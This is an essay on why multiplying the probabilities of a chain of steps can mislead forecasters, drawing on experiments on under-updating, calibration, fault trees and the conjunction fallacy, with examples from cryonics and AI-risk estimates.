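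Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2024), in *Contingent Belief Updating*, ran a larger experiment on how strongly people respond to imagined evidence. They showed 450 people the contents of two bags of blue and orange balls. A computer chose a bag at random and drew a ball, and participants estimated the probability that it came from each bag. Those who saw the ball's colour first were off by 7.2 percentage points on average. Those asked to suppose it was a particular colour were off by 4 points more, and practice did not help them.

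Both groups also drew weaker conclusions than they should have. Aina and colleagues measure this with an exponent on the strength of the evidence, where 1 is the correct response and anything lower is too weak. The exponent was 0.76 for a ball people had seen and 0.63 for one they imagined. Evidence that should move a belief from 50% to 80% moves it to about 74% with an exponent of 0.76 and about 71% with 0.63.

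A third group answered for both colours on the same screen. This removed the extra error when a blue ball was as informative about one bag as an orange ball was about the other, but it did not help otherwise. The steps of a forecast seldom have that symmetry, so imagining a step's failure alongside its success may not help a forecaster much. Of 38 economists the team surveyed beforehand, only one expected people who answered for both colours in advance to be less accurate than people who had seen the ball.

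Ngangoué and Weizsäcker (2019), in *Learning from unrealized versus realized prices*, found a similar weakness in a trading game. An asset's price gave information about its value because it reflected an earlier trader's decision to buy or sell. Some participants saw the price before trading, and others had to commit in advance to what they would do at each possible price. When the information in the price affected which trade was best, participants traded as if the price revealed nothing 37% of the time if it was hypothetical and 19% of the time if they had seen it. When they had to consider only one hypothetical price, the rate of good choices was about midway between those in the other two conditions, so having to think through many prices explains only part of the gap.

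These results give a rough estimate of how much under-updating lowers the forecast for a chain of steps. In the two-world example, the right answer is 7.4%. A forecaster who discounted the evidence from each success as Aina's participants discounted imagined balls would arrive at 3.0%, about 2.5 times too low, compared with 31 times too low if she neglected dependence altogether. With the exponent for balls that people had seen, she would arrive at 4.4%, so a good part of the error from under-updating would remain even if people updated as much on imagined evidence as on real evidence.

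Zhao's students came much closer to neglecting dependence altogether, possibly because they had to judge for themselves how closely one state tends to follow another, while Aina's participants knew exactly how informative each ball was. Forecasters also have to judge dependence for themselves. But the evidence is thin, because none of these experiments asked anyone to suppose four or five successes in a row, none tested experienced forecasters, and the one most like a political forecast had only twenty students in each group.

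## Reluctance to call any single step nearly certain

A forecaster who updates fully on the earlier successes still has to write down the high probabilities that result. In the two-world example, the correct probabilities for the last two steps were 90% and 93%, and in longer chains they can reach 99% or more for the later steps. Many people hesitate to give a single uncertain event a probability that high. Yudkowsky thought the danger was greatest for readers who have learned a lot about overconfidence. He asked them to imagine how his 90% and 80% for Trump's last two stages would have sounded without a prediction market to support them.

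### What a ceiling does to the product

If a forecaster never goes above 90%, a chain of ten steps cannot come out above 0.9¹⁰ = 35%, however safe the steps are. The limit depends heavily on where she stops:

| Highest probability she will give a step | Highest product, 5 steps | Highest product, 10 steps | Highest product, 24 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 8% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 29% |
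| 99% | 95% | 90% | 79% |

In an example devised for an argument about AI risk, someone splits a proposition that deserves a probability of 90% into 24 smaller claims that must all be true. Giving each claim 95% and multiplying produces 29%. To get back to 90%, the factors have to average about 99.6%, or odds of more than 200 to 1 on each claim.

Independent claims can each deserve odds this extreme, as the components of a reliable machine do, so the example doesn't show that the 24 claims are dependent. Dependence doesn't remove the need for extreme figures either. Suppose the 24 claims are mostly true or false together, and 95% is the right marginal probability for each. The first factor is then 95%, but the other 23, each conditional on the claims before it, have to average about 99.8%. A forecaster who understands the dependence but gives every factor 95% still gets 29%.

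Underconfidence of this size barely affects a forecaster's score when she answers one question at a time. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counted as 1 or 0. Saying 95% for a step when the right probability is 99.6% worsens the expected score by about 0.002. Multiplying 24 such steps gives 29% for the whole proposition when the right probability is about 90%, which worsens the expected score by 0.37, nearly 180 times as much. A forecaster with an excellent record on single questions could therefore be badly wrong when she multiplies her answers.

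Advice to avoid the ends of the probability scale makes sense for single questions. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, includes a prompt telling the models never to assign 0 or 1 unless an outcome is truly impossible or certain, because the scoring rule penalizes confident errors most heavily. The prompt still allows a forecast of 99.6%, but a person who remembers the advice only as "stay away from the ends" will not go that high.

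### Random error and missing information

Random error alone can make step probabilities too low, even when the forecaster isn't reluctant to give high ones. Suppose a step deserves 98% and the forecaster's judgments of such steps scatter around that value. The scatter can't be even in percentage points, because there are only two points above 98% and 98 below. Researchers therefore often use log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which spreads out probabilities near 0 and 1 and has no upper or lower limit. On this scale 98% is about 3.9. An error of one unit upwards gives 99.3%, which is 1.3 points too high, while an error of one unit downwards gives 94.7%, which is 3.3 points too low.

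If ten independent steps each have a probability of 98%, their joint probability is 82%. If the errors in judging them follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the judgments average about 97% and their products average about 73%. Each judgment is as likely to be too high as too low, yet more than four in five products are below 82%. The chances of failure roughly add up across the steps, so misjudging one step at 90% lowers the product more than misjudging several at 99% raises it.

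The pull towards the middle raises the estimates of unlikely steps. With the same noise, steps that should be given 10% are given 13% on average, and three of them multiply to 0.24% instead of 0.1%.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, used this effect to explain why the average of many people's forecasts of international events became more accurate when pushed away from 50%. Random error could also account for that, but it should not shift the median, since half the errors go each way. Pushing the median away from 50% improved accuracy too. Their explanation is that forecasters deliberately hold back to allow for information they think they are missing.

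In Baron and colleagues' model, this reluctance multiplies the log-odds by a constant below 1. If the constant were 0.8, a step that deserved 98% on all the available information would get 95.7%, and ten such steps would multiply to 65%. They do not consider this a bias, because someone who has seen only part of the evidence should be less sure than someone who has seen all of it. Giving less extreme probabilities may well improve her calibration, the match between her stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Her moderate step probabilities and their lower product may be right for her. The mistake is to average a group's probabilities for each step, multiply the averages, and treat the result as the best estimate that the group's combined knowledge can support.

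Correcting for this is not straightforward. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* points out that pushing forecasts outwards adds a free choice of how far to push. Baron and colleagues themselves found cases where the best adjustment was inwards, presumably because the original judgments were much too extreme.

### Fifty per cent as "no idea"

Some people apparently answer 50 in the sense of "fifty-fifty", to say that they have no idea. Several surveys had asked people how likely they thought fairly rare events were, such as dying from breast cancer or from smoking, and the answers included suspiciously many 50s. *Fifty-fifty=50%?* (Fischhoff and De Bruin, 1999) traced the excess to the format of the question in two studies. It appeared when people could write any number and disappeared when they had a scale with explicit options. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated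 probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) found a related pattern among 1,202 people, with a smaller excess of 50s when probabilities were presented as numbers than when they were presented only in words.

Someone who enters 50% to mean "no idea" for each of six steps, then multiplies them, ends up 98% sure that at least one step will fail. For a rare event, the same habit makes the estimate too high, since 50% is far above the true chance of dying from breast cancer. These findings are mostly about survey respondents, and they don't show that an experienced forecaster such as Silver was using 50% in this way.

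### Hard questions and easy questions

Calibration research generally finds people overconfident rather than too cautious. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviewed the experiments up to that time and found overconfidence in most tasks. When people gave a range that should contain an unknown quantity 98% of the time, the true value fell outside it in 20% to 50% of cases. If a forecaster's 98% steps came true only 80% of the time, matching the best of those results, a ten-step chain that she put at 82% should get about 11%.

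But the direction of the error depends on difficulty. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people general-knowledge and other questions with two possible answers. They picked the answer they thought likelier and gave a probability between 50% and 100% that it was right. Across 16 experiments and sub-experiments, the share of right answers ranged from 43% to 92%, while the average stated probability ranged only from 65% to 86%. The two figures had a correlation of 0.91, so people did sense which tests were harder, but they adjusted their probabilities too little. On the easiest test they were underconfident by at least 6 percentage points, and on the hardest they were overconfident by at least 22.

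Psychologists call this the hard–easy effect. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested whether it came from sorting the questions afterwards by giving one group of 48 people a hard test and another group of 45 an easy one. They got essentially the same curves as they had by sorting.

Errors in the estimates for single steps can make the joint probability of a chain much too low or much too high. If five independent steps should each be given 92%, their joint probability is 66%, but estimating each at 86% lowers it to 47%. If each should be given 43%, the joint probability is 1.5%, but estimating each at 65% raises it to 12%.

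These averages over many questions don't imply that people refuse to use the top of the scale. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Sieber in which twenty students gave probabilities to the four possible answers on a classroom exam. In 77% of their responses they put all the probability on one answer, and they were right 98.7% of the time. In a study of stock-market forecasts by Staël von Holstein, people claimed certainty in only 40 of 7,896 forecasts, and only 12 of the 40 were correct. So willingness to claim certainty varies a great deal with the task, and people who rarely claim it can still be wrong when they do.

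Forecasts of political events fall in between. In 1972, before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and Beyth asked 150 Israeli students for the probabilities of 15 possible outcomes. The students were neither experts nor practised at giving probabilities, but their 1,921 answers tracked the actual frequencies closely, except for a dip around 70% and errors at 0 and 100%.

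*LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) also found no general lean towards the middle when it compared the forecasts of seven language model versions with the results of soccer matches. The calibration curves roughly followed the ideal line, with no consistent bias. However, few soccer results are nearly certain. Even among the forecasts that the models rated most confident, the favoured outcome happened only 73% of the time, so the test has little bearing on whether the models could tell 95% from 99.6%.

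### How one forecaster can be both too cautious and too bold

By the early 1990s psychologists had two sets of findings that seemed to contradict each other. Studies that started from the correct probability and looked at people's estimates found that the estimates were too moderate. Calibration studies started from the estimates, looked at how often the events happened, and found that the estimates were too extreme. Erev et al. (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, showed that random error could produce both results from the same judgments.

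Suppose a forecaster judges equal numbers of steps whose correct probabilities are 70%, 80% and 90%. She gives the correct figure half the time and a neighbouring one otherwise, erring up and down equally often when the correct figure is 80%. She then gives the 90% steps an average of 85%, so she looks underconfident. But a third of the steps she calls 90% should be at 80%, so the steps she calls 90% happen only about 87% of the time, and she looks overconfident.

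Which of these matters for a chain depends on where its steps come from. If they are an ordinary mixture, she should lower her 90% to 87%, the adjustment a calibration study would support. If the steps come from cutting up a likely claim, nearly every one should get a high probability, and lowering her figures makes her estimate worse. Ten independent steps that each have a probability of 90% have a joint probability of 35%, but her unadjusted answers already give a product of only about 20% on average. Cutting up a likely claim amounts to setting an easy test, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that people are underconfident on easy tests.

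The noise account does not explain all overconfidence. Harvey (1997) argued that those who attribute overconfidence to random error seem to use "overconfidence" for something different from what psychologists set out to explain. Another proposed explanation was that experimenters had chosen unrepresentative questions, but Harvey reports that some overconfidence remained after researchers corrected for this. Six years after Erev's paper, critics were still disputing the noise account in *Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact?* (2000).

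Overconfidence about individual steps can also be disastrous. Plous recounts in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* that before Challenger exploded on the 25th space shuttle mission, NASA's official estimate was one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. A launch depends on many parts and procedures that all have to work, so an estimate that low requires giving each of them a probability of success very close to 1.

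Experience gives little help in deciding whether a step deserves 99% or 99.6%, although 24 such steps multiply to 79% in the first case and 91% in the second. In a hundred forecasts, a person would expect one failure at the first figure and probably none at the second. Tests of this size can miss much larger errors. Lichtenstein and colleagues report simulations in which someone who said 20% when she should have said 35%, and 80% when she should have said 70%, could look perfectly calibrated on a 100-question test up to half the time.

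Step probabilities tend to be too low when the steps are easy, when a forecaster has split a likely claim into many parts, or when the numbers are averages over people who each have only some of the relevant information. They tend to be too high when the forecaster knows little about a hard question and doesn't realize it. Noise also raises the estimates for unlikely steps.

A commenter under the repost of Yudkowsky's essay saw little evidence that the fallacy was common and worried much more about overconfidence caused by oversimplified models. Another replied that the fallacy itself produces overconfidence, since it leads to extreme answers. Both can be right, because a forecaster who sets the probability of each step too low can become too sure that the conclusion is false. In the 24-part example, each estimate of 95% is too low, and together they make the forecaster 71% sure that a proposition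 which deserves 90% is false. With 100 parts at 95%, she would be more than 99% sure. A warning about overconfidence would help if she applied it to the product, but she is more likely to apply it to the steps, which lowers the product further.

Kaufman described one remedy in the same discussion. After people criticized his cryonics estimate, he made a new model that left out the steps he thought very likely to succeed, and he removed most of the probability he had assigned to "other" things going wrong. Leaving out a step that deserves 99% makes the product 1% too high, whereas keeping it at 90% makes the product 9% too low. The error from leaving steps out grows with the number omitted, though. If twenty omitted steps each have a 99% chance of success, there is an 18% chance that at least one fails.

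## Steps that are not required and routes left off the list

Even when a forecaster judges every conditional probability correctly, the product is only the probability that all the listed steps happen. In *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a chapter for intelligence analysts, a scenario of three events, each 70% likely, has a probability of just over 34%, and a fourth such event lowers it to 24%. But adding a detail to one account of how a coup might happen does not make a coup less likely.

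### The full formula

The law of total probability divides the probability of an outcome between the case where every step happens and the cases where at least one fails:

P(outcome) = P(all steps happen) × P(outcome given all steps) + P(some step fails) × P(outcome given that some step fails).

If the steps together guarantee the outcome, the first term is the product of the chain. The second term covers every combination in which at least one step fails. Each step can happen or fail, so each added step doubles the number of combinations, to 8 for three steps, 64 for six and 1,024 for ten. With ten steps, the second term therefore covers 1,023 combinations, too many to judge sensibly one by one.

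Sorting the cases by which step fails first makes the task manageable, because it takes only one extra number per step. For three steps,

P(outcome) = p₁p₂p₃ + (1 − p₁)r₁ + p₁(1 − p₂)r₂ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)r₃,

where each p is the probability of a step given the earlier ones, and each r is the probability that the outcome still happens if that step is the first to fail.

Suppose a band hopes to play at a festival. It has to record a demo, an agent has to take it on, and the agent has to get it a slot. Each step has a probability of 70% given the ones before, so the product is 34%. But a band that agents have turned down can apply to the festival directly, and half of those that do so get in. This adds 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 10.5%, for a total of 45%. (Nothing else gets the band in, so r₁ and r₃ are zero.)

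Leaving out the direct application makes the estimate too low, but the 50% assigned to it has to cover everything that happens after the agent refuses. If half the direct applicants only got an audition, and 70% of those then got a slot, the total would be 42%. The 50% also has to be the chance for bands that agents have rejected. That is probably lower than the chance for bands in general, since agents and festivals look for many of the same things, so using the general figure would make the estimate too high.

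Alternative routes matter most when the product is small. With six steps at 50%, the product is 1.6%, so at least one step fails 98% of the time. If the outcome still happens in 5% of those cases, its probability is 6.5%, about four times the product. With five steps at 95%, the same 5% raises the estimate from 77% to only 78.5%.

### Optional steps, narrow steps and missing routes

The cautious friend's 1 in 64 estimate for the house purchase includes a step that is sometimes optional, because the seller's own purchase has to go through only if the seller is buying another house. If half of sellers are renting or moving in with family, and the other half's purchases go through half the time, this step blocks the sale in a quarter of cases, so its factor should be 75% instead of 50%. Arbital treats Trump's sixth stage as optional in the same sense.

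A necessary step can also be worded too narrowly. If the friend writes "gets a mortgage from her own bank" and gives it 50%, he leaves out the other lenders. If a broker finds another lender for 60% of the people whose own bank refuses, the factor should be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80%. Rewording the step as "gets the money" fixes this. An example from Kaufman suggests that trying out several narrow versions of a step can reveal that the broad version deserves a higher probability. Someone who gives 50% to "we go to war", and also 50% each to war with Russia and war with China, is contradicting themselves unless they expect neither war to happen without the other.

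Sometimes the list omits a whole route to the outcome. The buyer might inherit a house, or her landlord might offer to sell her the one she rents. A route like this needs its own chain of steps, since adjusting the probability of "has her offer accepted" would represent an inheritance poorly. To avoid counting the same success twice, the forecaster should add only the probability that the new route succeeds and the listed one fails.

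Kaufman's cryonics estimate assumed that a frozen brain would be scanned and run as a simulation. When Yudkowsky accused him of leaving out other routes, he gave physical revival a probability below 0.1%, because the chemicals that protect the tissue during freezing are so toxic. He thought a suggestion that other universes might copy preserved people was even less likely to work.

Whether a route that small matters depends on the purpose of the estimate. Another 0.1% could noticeably raise a total of 0.2%, but Kaufman wanted to decide whether to sign up for cryonics. His criterion in *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities*, the original version of the estimate, was a 1 in 33 chance, which is about 30 times as large as that extra 0.1%.

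A sceptic who takes the steps from someone else's argument is especially likely to miss other routes to the conclusion. People arguing for a conclusion choose premises that would be enough to establish it, but the conclusion may not require those premises. Multiplying the premises' probabilities therefore gives the probability that this one argument succeeds, and the conclusion could still be true for other reasons.

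### How much the omissions matter

Yudkowsky wrote that he had often seen forecasters overlook alternative routes to an outcome. aront argues that in most cases where someone alleges the fallacy, the listed premises would probably be true if the conclusion were true. As an example, aront gives an estimate of AI catastrophe, but can still imagine a catastrophe in which one of the premises is false.

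Neither of them counts cases, but the formula shows what the disagreement is about. If the steps guarantee the outcome, then

P(outcome) = P(all steps happen) / P(all steps happened, given the outcome).

The denominator is the share of the outcome's probability that comes through the listed path. If that share is 90%, the product is 10% below the right answer, and if it is 50%, the product is half the right answer. In the two-world example, neglected dependence made the estimate 31 times too low. For missing routes alone to cause an error that large, the share would have to be about 3%.

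This supports aront's view that alternative routes are usually the smaller problem, as long as the listed path's share is high. But aront also says that the probability of reaching the outcome by other routes is fairly small, which doesn't guarantee that the share is high. If other routes add five percentage points, the listed path's share is 87% when its product is 34%, but 24% when its product is 1.6%. A forecaster should therefore compare the probability of the other routes with the product, especially when a long chain has made the product tiny.

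The share also depends on how broadly the forecaster defines the outcome. For example, Harms objects that a five-stage estimate of extinction from AI leaves out deliberate misuse, gradual loss of human control and dangers nobody has thought of. Misuse is a missing route if the forecast covers any catastrophe caused by AI, but not if it covers only those that AI systems cause against their developers' wishes.

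### Testing whether a step is required

For each step, a forecaster can imagine that the outcome has happened and ask how sure she is that this step happened first. If she is almost certain, the step can stay as it is. If she is only fairly sure, the step is optional or defined too narrowly, or another route can lead to the outcome.

In the festival example, a band that plays has certainly recorded a demo. But only 34.3 of the 44.8 percentage points come through an agent, so for each of the other two steps, the chance that a band that plays completed it is 77%. Both figures are below 100% because some bands apply directly, so multiplying them would count the effect of direct applications twice. Dividing the 34% product by 77% once gives the correct 45%.

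Whether a step is required depends partly on the order of events. Nearly every band that plays a big festival has a large following afterwards, but the festival may have created that following. A forecaster who ignores this order could wrongly conclude that a band needs a large following to play a big festival.

Records are sometimes a better guide than imagination. To find out whether buyers need a mortgage, the friend can check how many recent buyers had one. For an outcome that has never happened, the forecaster has only her imagination, and if she knows just one story about how it could come about, every step in that story will seem necessary. The test is good for finding optional and narrow steps, but it can't reveal a route she has never thought of.

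Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied how well people notice such gaps. A fault tree sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches, and theirs covered the reasons a car might fail to start. They asked mechanics to divide 100 imagined cases among the branches. One group saw the full tree, which included ignition faults, fuel faults, vandalism and "all other problems". A second group saw a tree with three major branches missing. The second group should have moved the cases from those branches to "all other problems", but that entry grew only half as much as it should have. People who weren't mechanics missed even more.

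The mechanics had to account for all 100 cases, so they assigned the ones they failed to move to "all other problems" to the named branches. A forecaster who multiplies a chain of probabilities doesn't have to reach a fixed total. If she misses a route to the outcome, she leaves out its probability, and her estimate is too low.

### Entries for everything else

A forecaster who suspects that her list is incomplete can add an entry, usually called "other", for whatever she has not named. In a chain of steps, this entry usually covers other things that could go wrong, so it lowers the product. An entry for other routes to the outcome raises the estimate. Forecasters who include only the entry for unnamed obstacles will tend to make estimates that are too low.

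Several residual entries for unnamed obstacles can easily become too large in combination. Kaufman's first cryonics list had "other" entries at several stages, and he credits someone named Jim with pointing out that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, before he had counted any named obstacle. Five entries of about 24% each are enough to reach 75%, and none of them looks unreasonable alone. Kaufman cut his "other" entries after discussions with readers made him more confident that his list was complete.

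*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* presents a model of probability judgment that could explain this. In the model, people call to mind a limited number of cases and adjust the result towards the middle, which raises small probabilities. The more parts they judge separately, the more the sum of their answers exceeds their answer for the whole. Experiments have found the same pattern.

One residual entry for the whole chain is safer than one at every stage. Suppose someone estimates each obstacle's probability from eight cases, adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. If an obstacle has a 2% chance of blocking the outcome, her estimate will average 11.6%. Five such obstacles in a row leave a 90% chance of getting past them all, but she would estimate 54%. If she judged all five in a single entry, she would estimate 82%.

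The fault-tree experiments found the opposite error, a residual that was too small. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People might not think of the missing causes, they might be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they might not believe the experimenters' cover story. The results mainly supported the first explanation, though uncertainty about the branches added to the error in some cases. If people make the error because they don't think of the missing causes, telling them that the list is incomplete may not help much.

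The right size for an "other" entry also depends on how broad the named entries are. *Cryonics Probabilities*, a spreadsheet of several people's estimates, has one list with "other" at 0.2 and another, by the LessWrong user jimrandomh, with "other" at 0 and a note that the list is exhaustive. But jimrandomh's list also has an "insurmountable technical obstacle" at 0.3, which covers much of what someone else might have put under "other".

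Setting the residual to zero is still risky. *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone* (Derbyshire, 2026) repeats an example from Feduzi and Runde in which someone is estimating the proportion of red balls in an urn that she believes contains only red and black ones, and she draws a yellow ball. Bayesian updating cannot help her, because no evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero.

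A residual above zero avoids this problem, but its size remains a guess. Derbyshire recalls that the first full paper in the journal *Risk Analysis*, by Kaplan and Garrick, imagined a critic who worried only about the scenarios "you haven't thought of". Kaplan and Garrick replied by proposing a catch-all category, but acknowledged that it was difficult to give it a probability. The economist G. L. S. Shackle thought that a catch-all could work only if people gave up probabilities, which have to add up to 1. He proposed measuring how surprised someone would be if each possibility came true, so that adding a newly discovered possibility doesn't require changing the values given to the others. Derbyshire recommends this to risk analysts, but a forecaster who needs the probability of an outcome still has to put a number on the routes and obstacles she hasn't thought of.

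## The conjunction fallacy and the opposite error

Psychologists have reported since the 1950s that people overestimate the chance of several things all happening. Critics of multiple-stage estimates report the opposite error, in which forecasters list several things that must all happen and arrive at an estimate that is too low. Both can be true, because people in the experiments mostly combine the events in their heads, whereas a forecaster using stages guesses a probability for each one and multiplies them.

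### Linda, and the forecasters in Istanbul

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) gave students a short description of Linda, a clever and outspoken 31-year-old philosophy graduate who had worried about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear protests as a student. The students ranked eight statements about her by probability, including that she is a bank teller and that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second statement can't be more probable than the first. But 89% of students with no background in statistics ranked it higher, and so did 85% of doctoral students in decision science who had taken several advanced courses.

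Tversky and Kahneman attributed the error to people judging how well each statement fitted Linda. A separate group ranked the statements by how closely she resembled a typical member of each class, and their average rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with the average probability rankings. When the researchers described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone ranked the combination as less probable than either of its parts.

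Making the comparison more obvious reduced the error only gradually. When students had only the two statements to choose between, 85% of 142 chose the feminist bank teller. This fell to 57% when the bank teller statement included "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and to 56% when students chose which statement to bet on for a $10 prize. Among social science graduate students who had taken several statistics courses and rated each statement on a scale, 36% made the error. Despite their expertise, internists predicting patients' symptoms made the same error in 91% of direct comparisons on average.

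The experiment closest to real forecasting took place in July 1982 at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, with 115 participants who were mostly professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would invade Poland. The geometric mean was 0.14% for the suspension alone and more than three times as high, 0.47%, for the suspension and invasion together, even though both events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone. The gap was smaller for a 30% fall in American oil consumption, with means of 0.22% for the fall alone and 0.36% for the fall together with a dramatic price rise.

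No forecaster in Istanbul saw both versions, so none contradicted themselves. Tversky and Kahneman call this a conjunction error and reserve "fallacy" for people who compare the two events directly. One online commenter defended the forecasters, saying the second group had learned that an invasion of Poland could cause a rupture. On this view, the first group was at fault for failing to imagine that possibility.

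That defence has some force, because the experiment shows that the two averages are inconsistent but not which is wrong. If 0.47% was reasonable for invasion and suspension together, then suspension alone should have received at least 0.47%, and the first group's estimate was too low because it had overlooked a way suspension could happen. If 0.14% was reasonable for suspension, the second group's estimate was too high. Neither event happened in 1983, but both figures were far below 1%, so the outcome doesn't show which was better. Tversky and Kahneman write that people overestimate events that fit a story, underestimate those that don't, or both. Similarly, a student who gave Linda a 10% chance of being a feminist bank teller and a 5% chance of being a bank teller might have erred on either number.

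### Whether people misunderstood the question

Psychologists including Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig have objected that "probable" has several everyday meanings, only some of them mathematical. A student who ranks "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller" may be giving a sensible answer to a different question. These psychologists argue that this is why the error becomes much rarer when people are asked to count cases.

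Tversky and Kahneman had found that effect in a question about a health survey. They asked students what percentage of the men surveyed had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had also had a heart attack. The second figure can't exceed the first, but 65% of 147 students made it higher. When students instead estimated how many of 100 surveyed men fell into each group, the error rate was 25%. Tversky and Kahneman thought counting people makes it easy to see that one group contains the other. Hertwig and Gigerenzer thought a count simply leaves less room for misreading.

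The objection is plausible for Linda but weaker elsewhere. The percentage version of the health question doesn't use the word "probable", and most students still got it wrong. In another experiment, students picked a sequence of colours and bet that it would appear in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another added a green to the front. Whenever the longer sequence comes up, the shorter one does too, but 65% of the 125 students who played for a real $25 chose the longer one, presumably because its mix of colours looked more like the die.

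Other psychologists later repeated the test using bets and statements that could only be read as conjunctions, and found the fallacy as common under betting instructions as under the usual ones. The wording may well explain part of the effect in the Linda problem, but it would be hard to explain all of the results that way. Costello and Watts (2017) say the original finding helped turn psychologists away from the view that people are "intuitive statisticians".

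When students answering the health question first estimated what percentage of the men were over 55, the error rate fell from 65% to 31%. In the version that asked for counts, it fell from 25% to 11%. People who state a number for each part are less likely to give the whole a higher probability than one of its parts. This applies to chains because a forecaster who writes one out has to state a probability for every step.

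### Judging a joint probability by eye

The Linda experiments mostly collected rankings, so they show that people were inconsistent but not by how much. Bets and games of chance, where the experimenter knows the right answer, give better evidence of the size of the error.

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between gambles. One gamble paid if they drew a red marble from a bag that was half red. Another paid if they drew red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. Most people preferred the seven draws, although their chance of winning was 0.9⁷, or 48%, compared with 50% for the single draw. Most also preferred the single draw to a gamble that paid if they drew red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, which wins 52% of the time. The differences are small, but the choices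 suggest that people tend to overestimate the chance that several events will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one will.

In both comparisons, people judged the probability of the compound event to be closer to that of a single draw than it was. They overestimated the chance of succeeding on all seven draws at 90% each and underestimated the chance of succeeding at least once in seven tries at 10% each. A common explanation is anchoring: people start from the probability of one step and adjust it in the right direction but not far enough. If so, the error should grow with the number of steps and with how unlikely each one is.

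Cohen, Chesnick and Haran (1971), in *Evaluation of Compound Probabilities in Sequential Choice*, studied situations where success depends on a correct choice at each of several stages, such as picking a mode of transport on every leg of a journey. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who had worked on the fault-tree experiments, later collected their numbers and Bar-Hillel's alongside his own. Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, showed people sets of three spinners, each partly black, and asked for the probability that all three arrows would stop in the black. The averages from the three studies are close:

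| Probability of each of three steps | Correct joint probability | Cohen and colleagues | Bar-Hillel | Fischhoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 12.5% | 30% | not reported | 34% |
| 25% | 1.6% | 11% | 15% | 13% |
| 12.5% | 0.2% | not reported | not reported | 8% |

In Fischhoff's experiment, the same people then judged the spinners one at a time. Their answers were close to the true values, though they tended to overestimate the smallest. Multiplying these answers would therefore have come much closer to the truth than their direct estimates of the joint probabilities. Across his conditions, the direct estimates were too high by a factor of about 2 for middling joint probabilities and 10 to 100 for very small ones.

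People varied widely around these averages. Only 22% always gave a set of three spinners a probability no higher than that of its least likely spinner. Fischhoff classed the 45% who broke this rule at most twice in twelve sets as coherent, and the 27% who broke it at least ten times as noncoherent. Over the twelve sets, the coherent group's estimates averaged 6.8%, close to the correct average of 4.8%, while the noncoherent group's averaged 34%. But even the coherent group gave three spinners of 12.5% each a joint probability of about 2%, ten times too high.

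The setting made little difference. Fischhoff tried describing the spinners as a lottery. He also tried spinning them one after another and stopping at the first failure, and having them represent a landfill leaking, a person being exposed and an illness following. In a further test, 43 people made up unrelated events to match given probabilities, then estimated the probability of the events occurring together. In 42% of those judgments, they gave the combination a higher probability than its least likely part. Laying out the steps in order doesn't seem to correct the error if people still combine the probabilities by intuition.

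### Real events

Outside games of chance there is usually no correct answer to check against, so researchers compare people's answers to related questions. Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, used both repeatable and one-off events, with and without causal links between them. People's strategies varied with the situation, but all of them led to overestimates of the joint probability. Similarly, Tversky and Kahneman report that in earlier studies, people's direct estimates of a joint probability were generally higher than the product of their probability for one event and their conditional probability for the other.

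Khemlani, Lotstein and Johnson-Laird (2012), in *The Probabilities of Unique Events*, propose that people often estimate the probability of two events both happening by averaging their separate probabilities, and report two experiments in which people did so. Someone who gives one step 90% and another 50% might then give both together 70%, although the probability of both can't exceed 50%. Under that rule, adding more 90% steps to a chain of them would never lower the estimate. Averaging can't explain every error, though, because an average can't be higher than both of the numbers it comes from. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, a student whose best mile of the season was 4:06 is training for a race. Of 96 Stanford students, 48% thought he was more likely to both run the second half-mile under 1:55 and finish under four minutes than to do either one.

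Multiplying the spinners' marginal probabilities was correct because the spinners were independent. Real events may not be, so the product isn't necessarily more accurate than a direct answer. In the earlier example of a favourable and an unfavourable world, the product of the marginals was 0.24% and the right answer was 7.4%. Someone who answered 7% by instinct would appear to have overestimated thirtyfold if scored against the product. Using people's own conditional probabilities avoids this problem only if they condition properly, and the Princeton students who merely supposed a result hardly changed their estimates. Studies of real events therefore show that direct answers are usually higher than products, but not how much of the gap comes from error in the direct answers.

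### The same error run backwards

Fischhoff also reversed the task by giving people three blank spinners and asking them to colour in black sectors so that the chance of all three arrows landing in the black would equal a given figure. The sectors they drew were far too small. The table's third column gives the rough averages he reports, and the last column gives their product.

| Joint probability requested | Size each spinner needed | Size people drew | Joint probability of the drawing |
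| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 63% | about 40% | 6.4% |
| 12.5% | 50% | about 20% | 0.8% |
| 4.2% | 35% | about 12.5% | 0.2% |

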